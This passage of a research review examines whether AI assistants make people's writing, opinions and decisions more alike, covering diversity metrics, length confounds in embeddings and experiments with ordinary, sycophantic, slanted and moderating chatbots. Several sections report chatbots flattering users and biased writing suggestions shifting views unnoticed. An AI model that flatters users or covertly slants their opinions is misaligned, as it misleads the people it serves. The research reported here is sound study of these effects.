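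The *effective number* of ideas corrects for this. It is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the Shannon entropy, where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of people with each idea. The effective number is 10 for the evenly divided group and 1.65 for the lopsided one.

The *Vendi score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022, *The Vendi Score*) does a similar calculation without anyone labelling ideas. It uses a table of the similarities between all *n* texts, with each entry divided by *n*. The eigenvalues of that table, which add up to 1, replace the shares. The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and *n* if no two have anything in common.

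The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct answers, can distinguish groups that have the same average similarity. Suppose one group has four different stories, and every pair has a similarity of one third. Another group has two unrelated stories and one copy of each. The average similarity between pairs is one third in both groups, but the Vendi score is about 3.5 for the first and 2 for the second.

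| | Four different stories | Two stories and their copies |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct stories | 4 | 2 |
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Vendi score | 3.46 | 2 |

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures on collections whose diversity they controlled. They separated three components: how many categories a collection contains, how evenly its items are divided among them, and how different the categories are. For each component, they built series of five 10,000-item collections that differed only in that component, then checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. Mean pairwise distance, which carries the same information as mean pairwise similarity, did well on artificial data, but its correlation with the true ranking fell to roughly half on sentences from Wikipedia. On those sentences, the Vendi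 score averaged 0.77, and a measure called graph entropy did best, at 0.88. No measure responded to just one of the three components.

Su and colleagues' results are a good reason to report a second measure alongside average similarity. But their advice not to use mean pairwise distance at all goes further than their evidence supports for experiments on people. Their benchmark compared thousands of single sentences, whereas those experiments compare a few hundred stories or essays. Mean pairwise distance also did better with one of the other embedding models they tried.

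All these measures approximate what a reader would notice, so they can be checked against readers' judgments. People can judge whether two stories share a plot even if the stories share no phrases. But Doshi and Hauser's 293 stories form 42,778 pairs, far more than people could reasonably read, and Su and colleagues warn that writing quality can sway raters' judgments of diversity. Human ratings are therefore most useful for testing an automatic measure on a sample of pairs.

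### Pairs are not independent observations

An arm with 50 writers has 1,225 pairs of stories, but the pairs aren't independent, because each writer belongs to 49 of them. One person who submits a recipe instead of a story lowers all 49 similarities. A standard test that treats the pairs as independent will make the result look far more certain than it is. If the similarities of two pairs that share a writer have a correlation of 0.1, the true standard error is 3.3 times as large as the one from such a test.

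Averaging each writer's similarity to everyone else in the arm gives 50 scores instead of 1,225, but those scores still depend on one another. Jo and Raghavan therefore used a *jackknife*, which works as follows:

1. Compute the mean pairwise similarity of the arm.
2. Leave out one writer, with all of her pairs, and compute it again.
3. Repeat this for each writer in turn, which gives *n* slightly different values.
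4. Add up the squared distances of these values from their average, multiply by (n − 1)/n, and take the square root. The result is the standard error.

If leaving out a single writer changes the average a lot, the standard error will be large, as it should be. When a writer contributed several texts, the calculation has to leave out all of them together. If participants saw one another's work, it should leave out whole groups, for the same reason that the experimenter had to assign whole groups to each arm.

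### Similarity to the assistant's own text

Researchers also measure how similar people's texts are to the AI's. Two texts on the same question will resemble each other even if neither writer saw the other's, so this measurement needs a baseline from people who never saw the AI's text.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, show how large that baseline can be. They had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and write two pieces about it, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. They compared every piece with the suggestion for its task, including those written without seeing it. The average cosine similarity was 0.676 with the suggestion and 0.642 without, and chance could explain the difference (p = 0.086). Nearly all of the similarity was there without any AI, so 0.676 on its own would not show heavy borrowing.

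Other measures did show some influence. The share of words in common with the suggestion rose from 9.3% to 10.8%, and the match in positive or negative tone rose from 0.040 to 0.092. The effects came mainly from the task in which the AI supplied a complete answer rather than bullet points. Welzel and Vincent treat their tests as exploratory because they had few participants and several measures. The cosine result is too imprecise to rule out an effect on meaning.

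### How text length can imitate convergence

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) overturns an earlier finding by Liu, which seemed to show that AI had made only conservatives write more alike. Liu had analysed about six million comments from 2019 to 2025 on two Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. The similarity of right-leaning users' comments had been falling, but after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, it was 0.0081 above its earlier trend. The similarity of left-leaning users' comments changed much less.

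The embeddings came from DeBERTa, a language model that had not been trained to compare texts. Its embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, so even two random comments have a cosine similarity of 0.924. Longer comments lie closer to the centre of the cone, which makes them more similar to each other. The average length of right-leaning users' comments fell from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then levelled off, and their similarity followed the same pattern. A trend line fitted to the earlier years keeps falling, so the levelling off looks like a sudden rise in similarity.

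Liu and Shu confirmed this in several ways. First, they cut 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The authors and topics stayed the same, but the average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. That increase of 0.064 is eight times the size of the supposed break. Using an embedding model trained to compare sentences doesn't always solve the problem. With one such model, BGE, the average rose from 0.452 to 0.612, while with another, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

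Next, they ran a *length-only placebo*. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from all the groups and months, and repeated the original analysis. This kept the comment lengths but removed the information about who wrote what and when. Across fifty repetitions, the placebo data still reproduced 81% of the difference between right-leaning and left-leaning users. Chance could easily explain the remaining 19%.

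A short comment from 2019 might still differ in content from a short one from 2024, so Liu and Shu also built artificial data from a single pool of 8,000 long comments, cut to match the lengths of real comments from each month. Length alone reproduced 78% of the difference. They also simulated two groups in which nothing changed in December 2022, but one group's comments had become 30% shorter during the first two years. With DeBERTa, 55% of these simulations still showed a statistically significant break. Even with no change in length, the test wrongly found a break in 10–15% of runs, when the rate should have been 5%.

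Longer texts caused the same error on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Liu and Shu analysed 575,000 answers from eight of the sites. On two technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, similarity jumped after ChatGPT's release by about 1.6 times its usual month-to-month standard deviation. The placebo jumped even more, by 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations. Answers had grown from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other.

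A shared topic can also look like a shared way of writing. Comments in different threads became more alike for about two weeks around each of 30 American political events, such as impeachments and elections, because people were discussing the same news. When Liu and Shu removed each week's dominant topic from the embeddings, the increase disappeared. A rise in similarity caused by major news after 2022 could therefore be mistaken for an effect of AI.

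After controlling for length, neither camp's comments became abruptly more alike after ChatGPT. The bigger change was between the camps and came earlier. On r/AskConservatives, the squared distance between the average left-leaning and the average right-leaning comment fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022, then stayed flat. Over roughly the same years, right-leaning users' comments there became slightly less like one another, mostly because a few prolific authors and busy threads mattered less. The gap between the camps narrowed while the spread within one camp grew, as in the tax example. Liu and Shu chose their corrected measures after discovering the error, and they did not test why the camps converged.

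#### Which earlier findings are at risk

Liu and Shu also examined 31 studies that used embeddings to measure homogenization or diversity. They rated 10 of them as having at least a medium risk of the same error: 6 of the 12 that followed texts over time, and 4 of the 19 that compared groups at one time. None of the 12 studies whose methods they could verify had adjusted its similarity scores for length. The ratings are the researchers' own judgment and show only that the conditions for the error were present, so a study rated at risk may still be right.

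Liu and Shu checked Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, which got a low rating, by computing new embeddings of its 293 stories with all three models. Stories by writers who could request one AI idea were still more similar to each other than stories written without AI. The difference was 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations on Doshi and Hauser's own measure, compared with 0.56 in the original analysis. The AI-assisted stories were also 10–17% longer. After adjusting for length, the difference under DeBERTa was 0.21 standard deviations and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

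A common remedy for crowded embeddings, called *centering*, reversed this result with all three models, making the AI-assisted stories seem *more* varied. In centering, researchers subtract the average embedding of all the texts from each one, then usually rescale what remains to length 1. The AI-assisted stories had been closer to the overall average, so subtracting it left short remainders pointing in many directions. Rescaling these to length 1 made small differences look as large as big ones. When Liu and Shu instead measured each story's squared distance from the centre of its own group, without rescaling, the original effect returned.

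Their advice for future studies amounts to seven steps:

1. Report how similar random pairs of texts are, and how much of the score comes from a single direction in the embedding space. For DeBERTa on Reddit, one direction accounted for 99.9%.
2. Use an embedding model trained to compare sentences.
3. Compare texts of similar length, and avoid centering followed by stretching. Squared distance from the group's centre is safer.
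4. Run the length-only placebo and print its result next to the main one. It reuses the embeddings already computed, so it costs almost nothing.
5. Separate the effect of a shared topic from that of a shared way of writing.
6. Repeat the analysis with several embedding models and several starting dates.
7. Run it on artificial data with no real effect, to learn how often it gives a false alarm.

Step 3 needs some care in an experiment, because an assistant can make people's texts longer. If it does, comparing only stories of equal length matches unaided writers who wrote unusually long stories with AI users who wrote unusually short ones, and these two groups may differ in other ways. Reporting the result with and without the adjustment would show how much the adjustment changes it.

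### The Artificial Hivemind

The lack of a good baseline also affects the best-known evidence that AI models give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. In their most famous example, the models' metaphors about time seemed to fall into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". If different assistants are this alike, giving people different ones would do little to keep their answers from converging.

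For comparison, Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random and got similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. But random pairs mostly answer different requests, so they differ in topic as well as in ideas. The paper now describes these pairs as a reference point for the similarity scale, not as a matched baseline.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison by pairing original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity in the original study therefore comes from answering the same question in the same language and format. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as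 often, however, so some of the effect remains.

Labelling the metaphors showed that the two clusters found with embeddings were really one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones. Of the original models' 2,150 answers about time, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. Fifteen newer models used a river in 80.5% of 750 answers, which is still a great deal of agreement, though time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The agreement may not be peculiar to AI, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Nobody has collected human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with online workers but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

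They also found that measures of diversity can disagree. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, a measure closely related to the Vendi score rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction may have changed the wording far more than the ideas. But the language model that labelled the ideas also failed to classify many more of the answers written under this instruction, so the count could have left out some new ideas.

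According to Schaeffer and colleagues, nobody has checked any measure of similarity in meaning against human judgment at the scale and on the kinds of requests that such claims now cover. The closest attempts are smaller. Tevet and Berant (2021) found that the cosine of sentence embeddings tracked differences in content better than other automatic measures, but worse than human raters. It also did worse when it could not rely on differences in wording. Schaeffer and colleagues propose having people judge the similarity of matched sets of answers, then testing which measures agree with those judgments.

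Experiments on people avoid part of this problem because some participants answer the same question without an assistant, which provides the human baseline that *Artificial Hivemind* lacks. A higher similarity score among the assisted answers than among the unaided ones is evidence that something about the texts has converged. It is still unknown how large the increase must be for a reader to notice.

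## Do conversations with an assistant bring people's opinions and choices closer together?

In a 2026 experiment on thirty economic tasks, chatting with an ordinary chatbot brought people's decisions closer together. In another experiment, on political proposals, opinions did not converge and may even have spread out slightly. Other studies have found that chatbots built to flatter, take sides or argue for moderation can change people's minds, but most report only how far the average opinion moved, which doesn't show whether people ended up more alike.

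### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the experiment on decisions in March 2026 with 1,510 American adults, each of whom faced ten of the thirty tasks. Seven tasks, such as working out a taxpayer's bill, had a correct answer. The rest depended at least partly on taste, conscience or guesswork. In these, participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or how far to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Decisions on 24 of the tasks could affect participants' pay.

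Each task went as follows:

1. The participant read the problem and answered two questions that checked whether she had understood it.
2. She chose which of two ways she was leaning, for example toward sending the stranger little or nothing, or toward sending a substantial amount.
3. Chance decided whether she would chat with an ordinary chatbot, chat with a more sycophantic one, or skip the chat. Everyone did three or four tasks under each condition.
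4. If she got a chat, it opened with a ready-made message that described the problem and stated her leaning. She could edit this message, but people did so in only 14% of chats. The chat lasted about three minutes.
5. She made her final decision and rated how certain she was.

The ordinary chatbot tended to side with the user. Conlon and Schwardmann had another language model check each conversation for arguments on either side of the decision, and 62% of the arguments the chatbot raised favoured the side the participant leaned towards. On each of the thirty tasks, the chatbot also agreed with participants more than it disagreed.

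Chatting with the assistant nevertheless brought the two camps closer together. Without a chat, the average decisions of people who leaned opposite ways were 1.03 standard deviations apart. A chat reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both camps moved by nearly the same amount. The gap narrowed significantly with both models that ran the chatbot, by 0.18 standard deviations with GPT-4o and 0.24 with the newer GPT-5.2.

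About a third of the main estimate depends on how one scores three tasks that offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. If a chat just made people choose more erratically, those who had leaned toward cooperating could only move away from it, and the gap would shrink without the chatbot persuading anyone. Conlon and Schwardmann repeated the analysis, replacing choices on these three tasks with participants' certainty that one option was right. The effect fell to 0.14 standard deviations, which is still very unlikely to be due to chance. Erratic choices are a poor explanation for the effect on the other tasks, because most decisions there were far from the ends of the scale, and the chats made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

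The gap narrowed on 25 of the 30 tasks. The narrowing was at least marginally significant (p < 0.10) on 10 of them, whereas chance alone would produce one or two such results. The only comparable widening was in how much people would pay for two bags of coffee (p = 0.054).

The table shows how the gap changed for different types of task. For the three tasks with two options, it shows the gap in people's certainty instead of their choices. The last column gives the average prediction for each task from researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to forecast the results.

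| Type of task | Change in gap (standard deviations) | Experts' average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.14 | +0.08 |
| Correct answer | −0.18 | +0.05 |
| No correct answer | −0.13 | +0.09 |
| Moral or social | −0.07 | +0.13 |
| Not moral or social | −0.16 | +0.06 |
| Financial | −0.15 | +0.07 |

Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant differences between types of task. But the estimate for moral and social tasks is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.21 to +0.07, so the experiment can't establish that chatting brings moral decisions closer together.

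Most of the experts surveyed expected the opposite result. Of the 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 84.7% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two camps further apart. Only 10.0% predicted as much convergence as occurred. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which Conlon and Schwardmann concede may have made the experts more pessimistic.

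### How agreeable advice can narrow a gap

Although 62% of the chatbot's arguments supported the participant's leaning, some of the other 38% may have been new to the participant. In one conversation, a participant was leaning toward putting little into a fund shared with two strangers. The chatbot acknowledged that holding back was tempting but also suggested a moderate contribution as a middle option. The participant put in $1.61 of the available $3.

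Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chats narrowed the gap largely by passing on information. The gain in accuracy fits this explanation. So does the finding that the camps moved closer together when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments, stated more checkable facts or, on tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number close to that answer. Neither the length of the chat nor the number of questions the chatbot asked made a difference, which suggests that people did not converge just because they had more time to think.

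These are correlations, and what a participant writes affects what the chatbot replies. For example, someone already open to changing her mind may ask for opposing arguments. One check avoids this problem by using only the chatbot's first replies to the ready-made messages, before participants wrote anything themselves. On tasks where these replies favoured the user's leaning more heavily, the gap narrowed less.

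Some of the convergence could also come from compromise. In several of the conversations that Conlon and Schwardmann reproduce, the chatbot proposes a middle option, such as an even split between savings and stocks. If chatbots do this often, people on both sides will move toward the middle even if they learn nothing. The gain in accuracy suggests that compromise is not the whole explanation, but that gain comes from only seven of the thirty tasks.

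Conlon and Schwardmann offer a model that may explain why people did not become more extreme even though 62% of the arguments were supporting ones. In it, users expect a chatbot to flatter them and discount what it tells them, so their decisions diverge only when it flatters them more than they are used to or when they don't notice the flattery. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, reach a similar but less reassuring conclusion. In their model, users who see through political flattery aren't misled but still learn less, because advice meant to please depends less on the facts. Users who don't see through it mistake it for information and polarize.

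The gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly (0.26 standard deviations) than among those who used it less often (0.10), as the first model predicts. But the weekly users also found the chats more useful. They may have trusted the chatbot more and followed its advice, which would produce the same pattern without any discounting.

### Sixty-five policy proposals

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports an experiment that found a different pattern for political opinions. It uses *deliberative polls* as a standard for judging whether an assistant's influence on opinions is good or bad. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then states its views again. Hewitt and colleagues reasoned that an assistant's influence is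 less worrying if it moves people in the same direction as this process does.

The study used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half concerned US policy, such as taxes, benefits, voting and energy, and the rest concerned how chatbots should behave. Each of the 4,088 participants rated the proposals for one of twelve topics on a scale of 0 to 10, chatted with a randomly assigned model, and rated the proposals again. The six models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average, and the control group chatted about travel.

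About 44% of participants said the chat had changed their views, and the average rating moved by 0.94 points on US policy and 1.30 points on chatbots. When the polls had raised or lowered average support for a proposal, the chats tended to move it in the same direction (p = 0.02 for US policy and 0.01 for chatbots). The control group showed no such pattern.

But participants' views did not become more alike.

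| Change after the discussion, in points on a 0–10 scale | Chat with an assistant | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinions on US policy | +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | +0.03 | −0.31 |

The spread also rose by 0.10 on the questions about chatbots. The increase in spread was statistically significant compared with the participants' own earlier answers (p < 0.01) but not compared with the control group (p = 0.07), so some of it may come from answering the same questions twice. The control group had only about 85 people per topic, too few to measure a small change in spread precisely. If opinions on a typical proposal have a standard deviation of 3 points, an increase of 0.1 is only about 3%. The safest reading is that the chats did not produce the convergence seen in the polls, and it remains uncertain whether they pushed opinions apart.

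The comparison with the polls is also limited because they took place years earlier with other participants, who spent much longer on the issues and talked to one another. People in a discussion group may move closer together partly because they want to get along, a pressure that someone alone with a chatbot doesn't feel. An average can also move in the right direction for bad reasons. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, an essay on the project by Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, acknowledges that the models might have used faulty or one-sided arguments.

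### Why the two experiments may differ

Part of the contrast may come from what the researchers measured. Conlon and Schwardmann report that the gap between two camps fell from 1.03 to about 0.81 standard deviations, but such a gap can narrow while the overall spread hardly changes. If the spread inside each camp stayed the same, the standard deviation of the whole group fell by only about 5%. A rise of 6 or 7% in the spread inside each camp would have offset that fall. The total spread may therefore have barely changed, as in the experiment on proposals.

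This can't be the whole explanation, because Hewitt and colleagues also measured a gap, and it did not narrow. But their gap was between Democrats and Republicans, who may have disagreed little to begin with on many questions about chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between people who leaned opposite ways on the question itself. A fairer comparison would use the public data from *DeliberationBench* to divide participants by their first answer to each proposal, then check whether the two sides moved closer together than they did in the control group.

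The experiments also used different tasks, which may help explain their different results. A participant who has to estimate a tax bill or divide real money has a reason to look for a better answer, and the chatbot can often help her find one. A participant who rates a proposal from 0 to 10 risks nothing by keeping her opinion, and most positions have reasonable arguments behind them. Conlon and Schwardmann's results modestly support this explanation, since convergence was weakest on moral and social tasks, though that difference could be due to chance. But the gap did narrow on tasks without a correct answer, so convergence does not require one.

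Hewitt and colleagues also pooled answers from people who had talked to six different models, but differences between the models probably don't explain why opinions spread out. If the models had pulled people in different directions, the overall spread could have grown even if each model's users had converged. With an initial standard deviation of 3 points, though, the six groups' average opinions would need a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 points to raise the overall spread by 0.1. That is most of the distance that the average participant moved on US policy. The models' effects differed significantly on only one of the twelve topics, and that difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. With about 43 people per model on each topic, the experiment could have missed small differences, but probably not ones this large.

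The spread may also have risen because some participants had no opinion to begin with. Someone who has never thought about how human-like a chatbot should be will probably choose a number near 5. After ten minutes of discussion she may know enough to take a side, and if others like her take the opposite side, the spread rises without anyone becoming more partisan. This couldn't happen in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where everyone had to choose a direction before the chat. However, the spread did not rise more on the unfamiliar questions about chatbots than on US policy, which makes this explanation less convincing.

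Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, since an assistant is less likely than a fellow citizen with opposing views to challenge a user, but they did not test this. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot was also sycophantic and still narrowed the gap, so sycophancy can be the reason only if assistants are more sycophantic about politics or if sycophancy has a stronger effect there. There is some evidence for the first possibility. In research reported by Penn State, language models mirrored users' political views more when they could infer those views from the conversation.

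### Chatbots built to flatter

To test extra flattery, Conlon and Schwardmann gave their more sycophantic chatbot one additional instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The share of supporting arguments rose from 62% to 77%, and most of the convergence disappeared. The gap was only 0.03 standard deviations narrower than without a chat, a difference that chance could easily explain. Flattery therefore reduced convergence, but even this much did not push decisions apart.

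It did make participants more certain that the right decision lay on the side they had first favoured, widening the gap between the camps on this measure by 0.12 standard deviations. Their decisions showed no polarization, so whether a study found any would depend on whether it measured certainty or decisions.

This may help explain why flattery looks more harmful in research on political attitudes. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, whereas validation mainly made the chats more enjoyable.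 Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments was a better predictor of how much the gap narrowed than flattering language was.

These chatbots had instructions to be agreeable or disagreeable. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models that Rathje and colleagues tested had no effect on political attitudes. This result agrees with the experiment on policy proposals, where ordinary assistants neither brought the parties closer together nor clearly drove them apart.

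Even deliberate attempts to strengthen opinions can fail. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 tried either to strengthen or to weaken the views of 1,968 people on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the experiment found no evidence that they could make anyone more confident. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Rathje and colleagues. The two studies used different topics, models and instructions, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

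Chatbots may have more influence on personal disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to repair a conflict. If both parties to a quarrel consulted such a chatbot, they might well end up further apart. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison chatbot had been told *not* to flatter, so the experiments can't show whether a quarrel would have gone better without AI.

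Whether assistants become more sycophantic depends partly on what users want. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and considered the sycophantic ones unbiased. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The two findings are compatible if people like a chatbot that agrees with them but already get about as much agreement as they want from the ordinary one.

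### Assistants with a slant

An assistant with a slant seems more likely to make people agree with each other than one that flatters them, because it gives everyone arguments for the same side rather than giving each user arguments for her own.

In an early test, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to suggest text either for or against social media. The suggestions affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterward.

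Further studies have built on this experiment. In March 2026, *Science Advances* published one led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech, which again used biased writing suggestions but covered several political and social issues. Scientific American reports that participants' positions moved toward the AI's, and that most participants noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views. Warning them before or after the task did not help. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the suggestions could influence even people who ignored them.

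The suggestions also had a stronger effect than showing people prewritten arguments, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers think this is because people who accept a suggestion are in effect writing the biased view themselves, and writing in support of a view can change a person's attitude. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an account of how this happens. People who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and elaborate on the assistant's. For example, someone writing about social media starts from the assistant's opinion of it instead of her own experience.

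These findings are about changes in the average opinion, which can shift without people becoming more alike. Jakesch and colleagues gave some participants suggestions in favour of social media and others suggestions against it, which pushed the two groups' opinions in opposite directions.

An experiment with partisan chatbots gives a better idea of what happens to the gap between people's opinions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each discussed two obscure topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without being told about the slant. One was a topic that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, and the other was one that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end.

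The table shows how far opinions moved compared with those of people who used the neutral chatbot. Positive numbers are shifts in a conservative direction. The numbers come from a statistical model of ordered answers and are not points on the opinion scale.

| Topic and chatbot | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative topic, liberal chatbot | −0.85 | −0.79 |
| Conservative topic, conservative chatbot | +0.98 | +0.19 (not significant) |
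| Liberal topic, liberal chatbot | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.20 (not significant) |
| Liberal topic, conservative chatbot | +1.44 | +1.42 |

In the first and last rows, Democrats and Republicans moved by about the same amount in the same direction. That shifts the average opinion considerably but probably leaves the gap between the parties much as it was. The gap appears to narrow only in the second row, where Democrats became more favourable to the conservative topic, while Republicans, who mostly agreed with the chatbot already, had little room to move. Fisher and colleagues analysed the parties separately, so comparing the two columns is only a rough guide. The neutral chatbot itself moved both parties in a liberal direction on the liberal topics, which may be why the liberal chatbot had no further effect there.

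In a second task, participants acted as a mayor and divided a budget among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. These changes would bring the parties closer together, but only because the experiment randomly assigned these participants a chatbot from the other side. If Democrats chose liberal chatbots and Republicans chose conservative ones, their budgets would probably move further apart. This is a real possibility wherever slanted assistants are available, because people prefer chatbots that agree with them.

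### Chatbots told to moderate

Some researchers have also used AI persuasion to try to reduce disagreement. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 Americans how much support the United States should give Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (whatever it takes to win). Half then talked for up to six minutes with a version of GPT-4o instructed to persuade them to choose 4, which meant keeping support at its current level. It also had fact-checked arguments for moving people toward the centre from either side.

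Among people who talked to the moderating chatbot, the gap between liberals and conservatives fell by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58 points. It did not change in the control group. The change came from a minority, as most people kept their original opinion. Walter contacted the participants again a month later in what looked like an unrelated survey, and those who had talked to the chatbot were still closer to the centre than the control group.

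Here the average distance from the centre and the gap between the camps both fell, which is clearer evidence of convergence than a shift in the average. But this result shows what a chatbot can do when it is told to move people toward a particular position, and an ordinary assistant has no such target. With different instructions, the chatbot could presumably have drawn people toward 2 or 6, as the partisan chatbots drew both parties toward one side.

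The control group and the choice of participants also limit what the experiment can show about everyday use. The control group's chatbot had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in their existing opinion, so neither group used an assistant that behaved as assistants normally do. Walter also excluded everyone who initially chose 4, the most popular answer, so the results apply only to people who already leaned one way.

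In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the moderating chatbot with human persuaders, who could earn a $1 bonus, and with a written list of the same arguments. People in all three groups moved toward the centre, though the change among those who talked to a human could be due to chance, and the groups did not differ significantly. The experiment had no control group without persuasion, and Walter had again excluded people at the centre, so some of the movement could come from participants who happened to give a less extreme answer the second time.

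The written list did at least as well as the chatbot, even though people enjoyed the chatbot more and felt that it addressed their concerns better. This suggests that much of the convergence came from the arguments themselves and would have occurred without a conversation. In the experiment with writing suggestions, however, the AI changed people's views more than prepared arguments did. This may be because participants in that experiment were composing their own text with the AI's words in front of them, whereas Walter's participants only had to read or discuss the arguments.

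## Does help from an assistant make people's writing and ideas more alike?

In most experiments, people who use an assistant write texts that are more alike than those of unaided writers, though usually only slightly. The added similarity is partly in ideas and arguments and partly in wording. The effect is stronger when people keep more of the assistant's text. It weakens, but does not disappear, when they are paid to be original.

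### Short stories with AI ideas

The best-known experiment on this question is still Doshi and Hauser's, in which 293 writers each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults on a randomly assigned topic. Of these writers, 95 worked alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Most of those who could ask for ideas did so (82 of the 100 and 93 of the 98). Another 600 people then rated six stories each.

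| Change compared with writers who had no AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (100-point scale) | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Similarity to an AI idea (100-point scale) | +4.29 | +4.11 |

"Usefulness" here mainly meant whether a publisher could turn the story into a book. Readers also found the AI-assisted stories more enjoyable and more likely to contain a plot twist, but no funnier. However, writers with access to AI ideas rated their own stories about the same as writers without access did.

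The gains went almost entirely to the less creative writers. Before the task, everyone took a short creativity test that asked for ten words as different from one another as possible. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, which put their stories level with those of high scorers. The stories therefore converged in quality as well as in content, though the convergence in quality is easy to welcome because the weaker stories improved.

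Similarity increased slightly less when writers could request up to five ideas instead of one, but chance could easily explain the difference. Writers allowed five ideas requested only 2.55 on average, all from the same model. Liu and Shu's re-analysis also found an increase in similarity, though it was smaller after they adjusted for length.

Doshi and Hauser chose not to reward writers for good or creative stories, and they let the AI help only with the initial idea. Both choices could have affected how similar the stories became, and other experiments have varied them.

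### Suggestions while writing

An assistant can also supply the text itself. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 people with experience in writing or copyediting to write essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. When working with a model, the writer could press a key to see five suggested continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. The study produced 100 essays of each kind.

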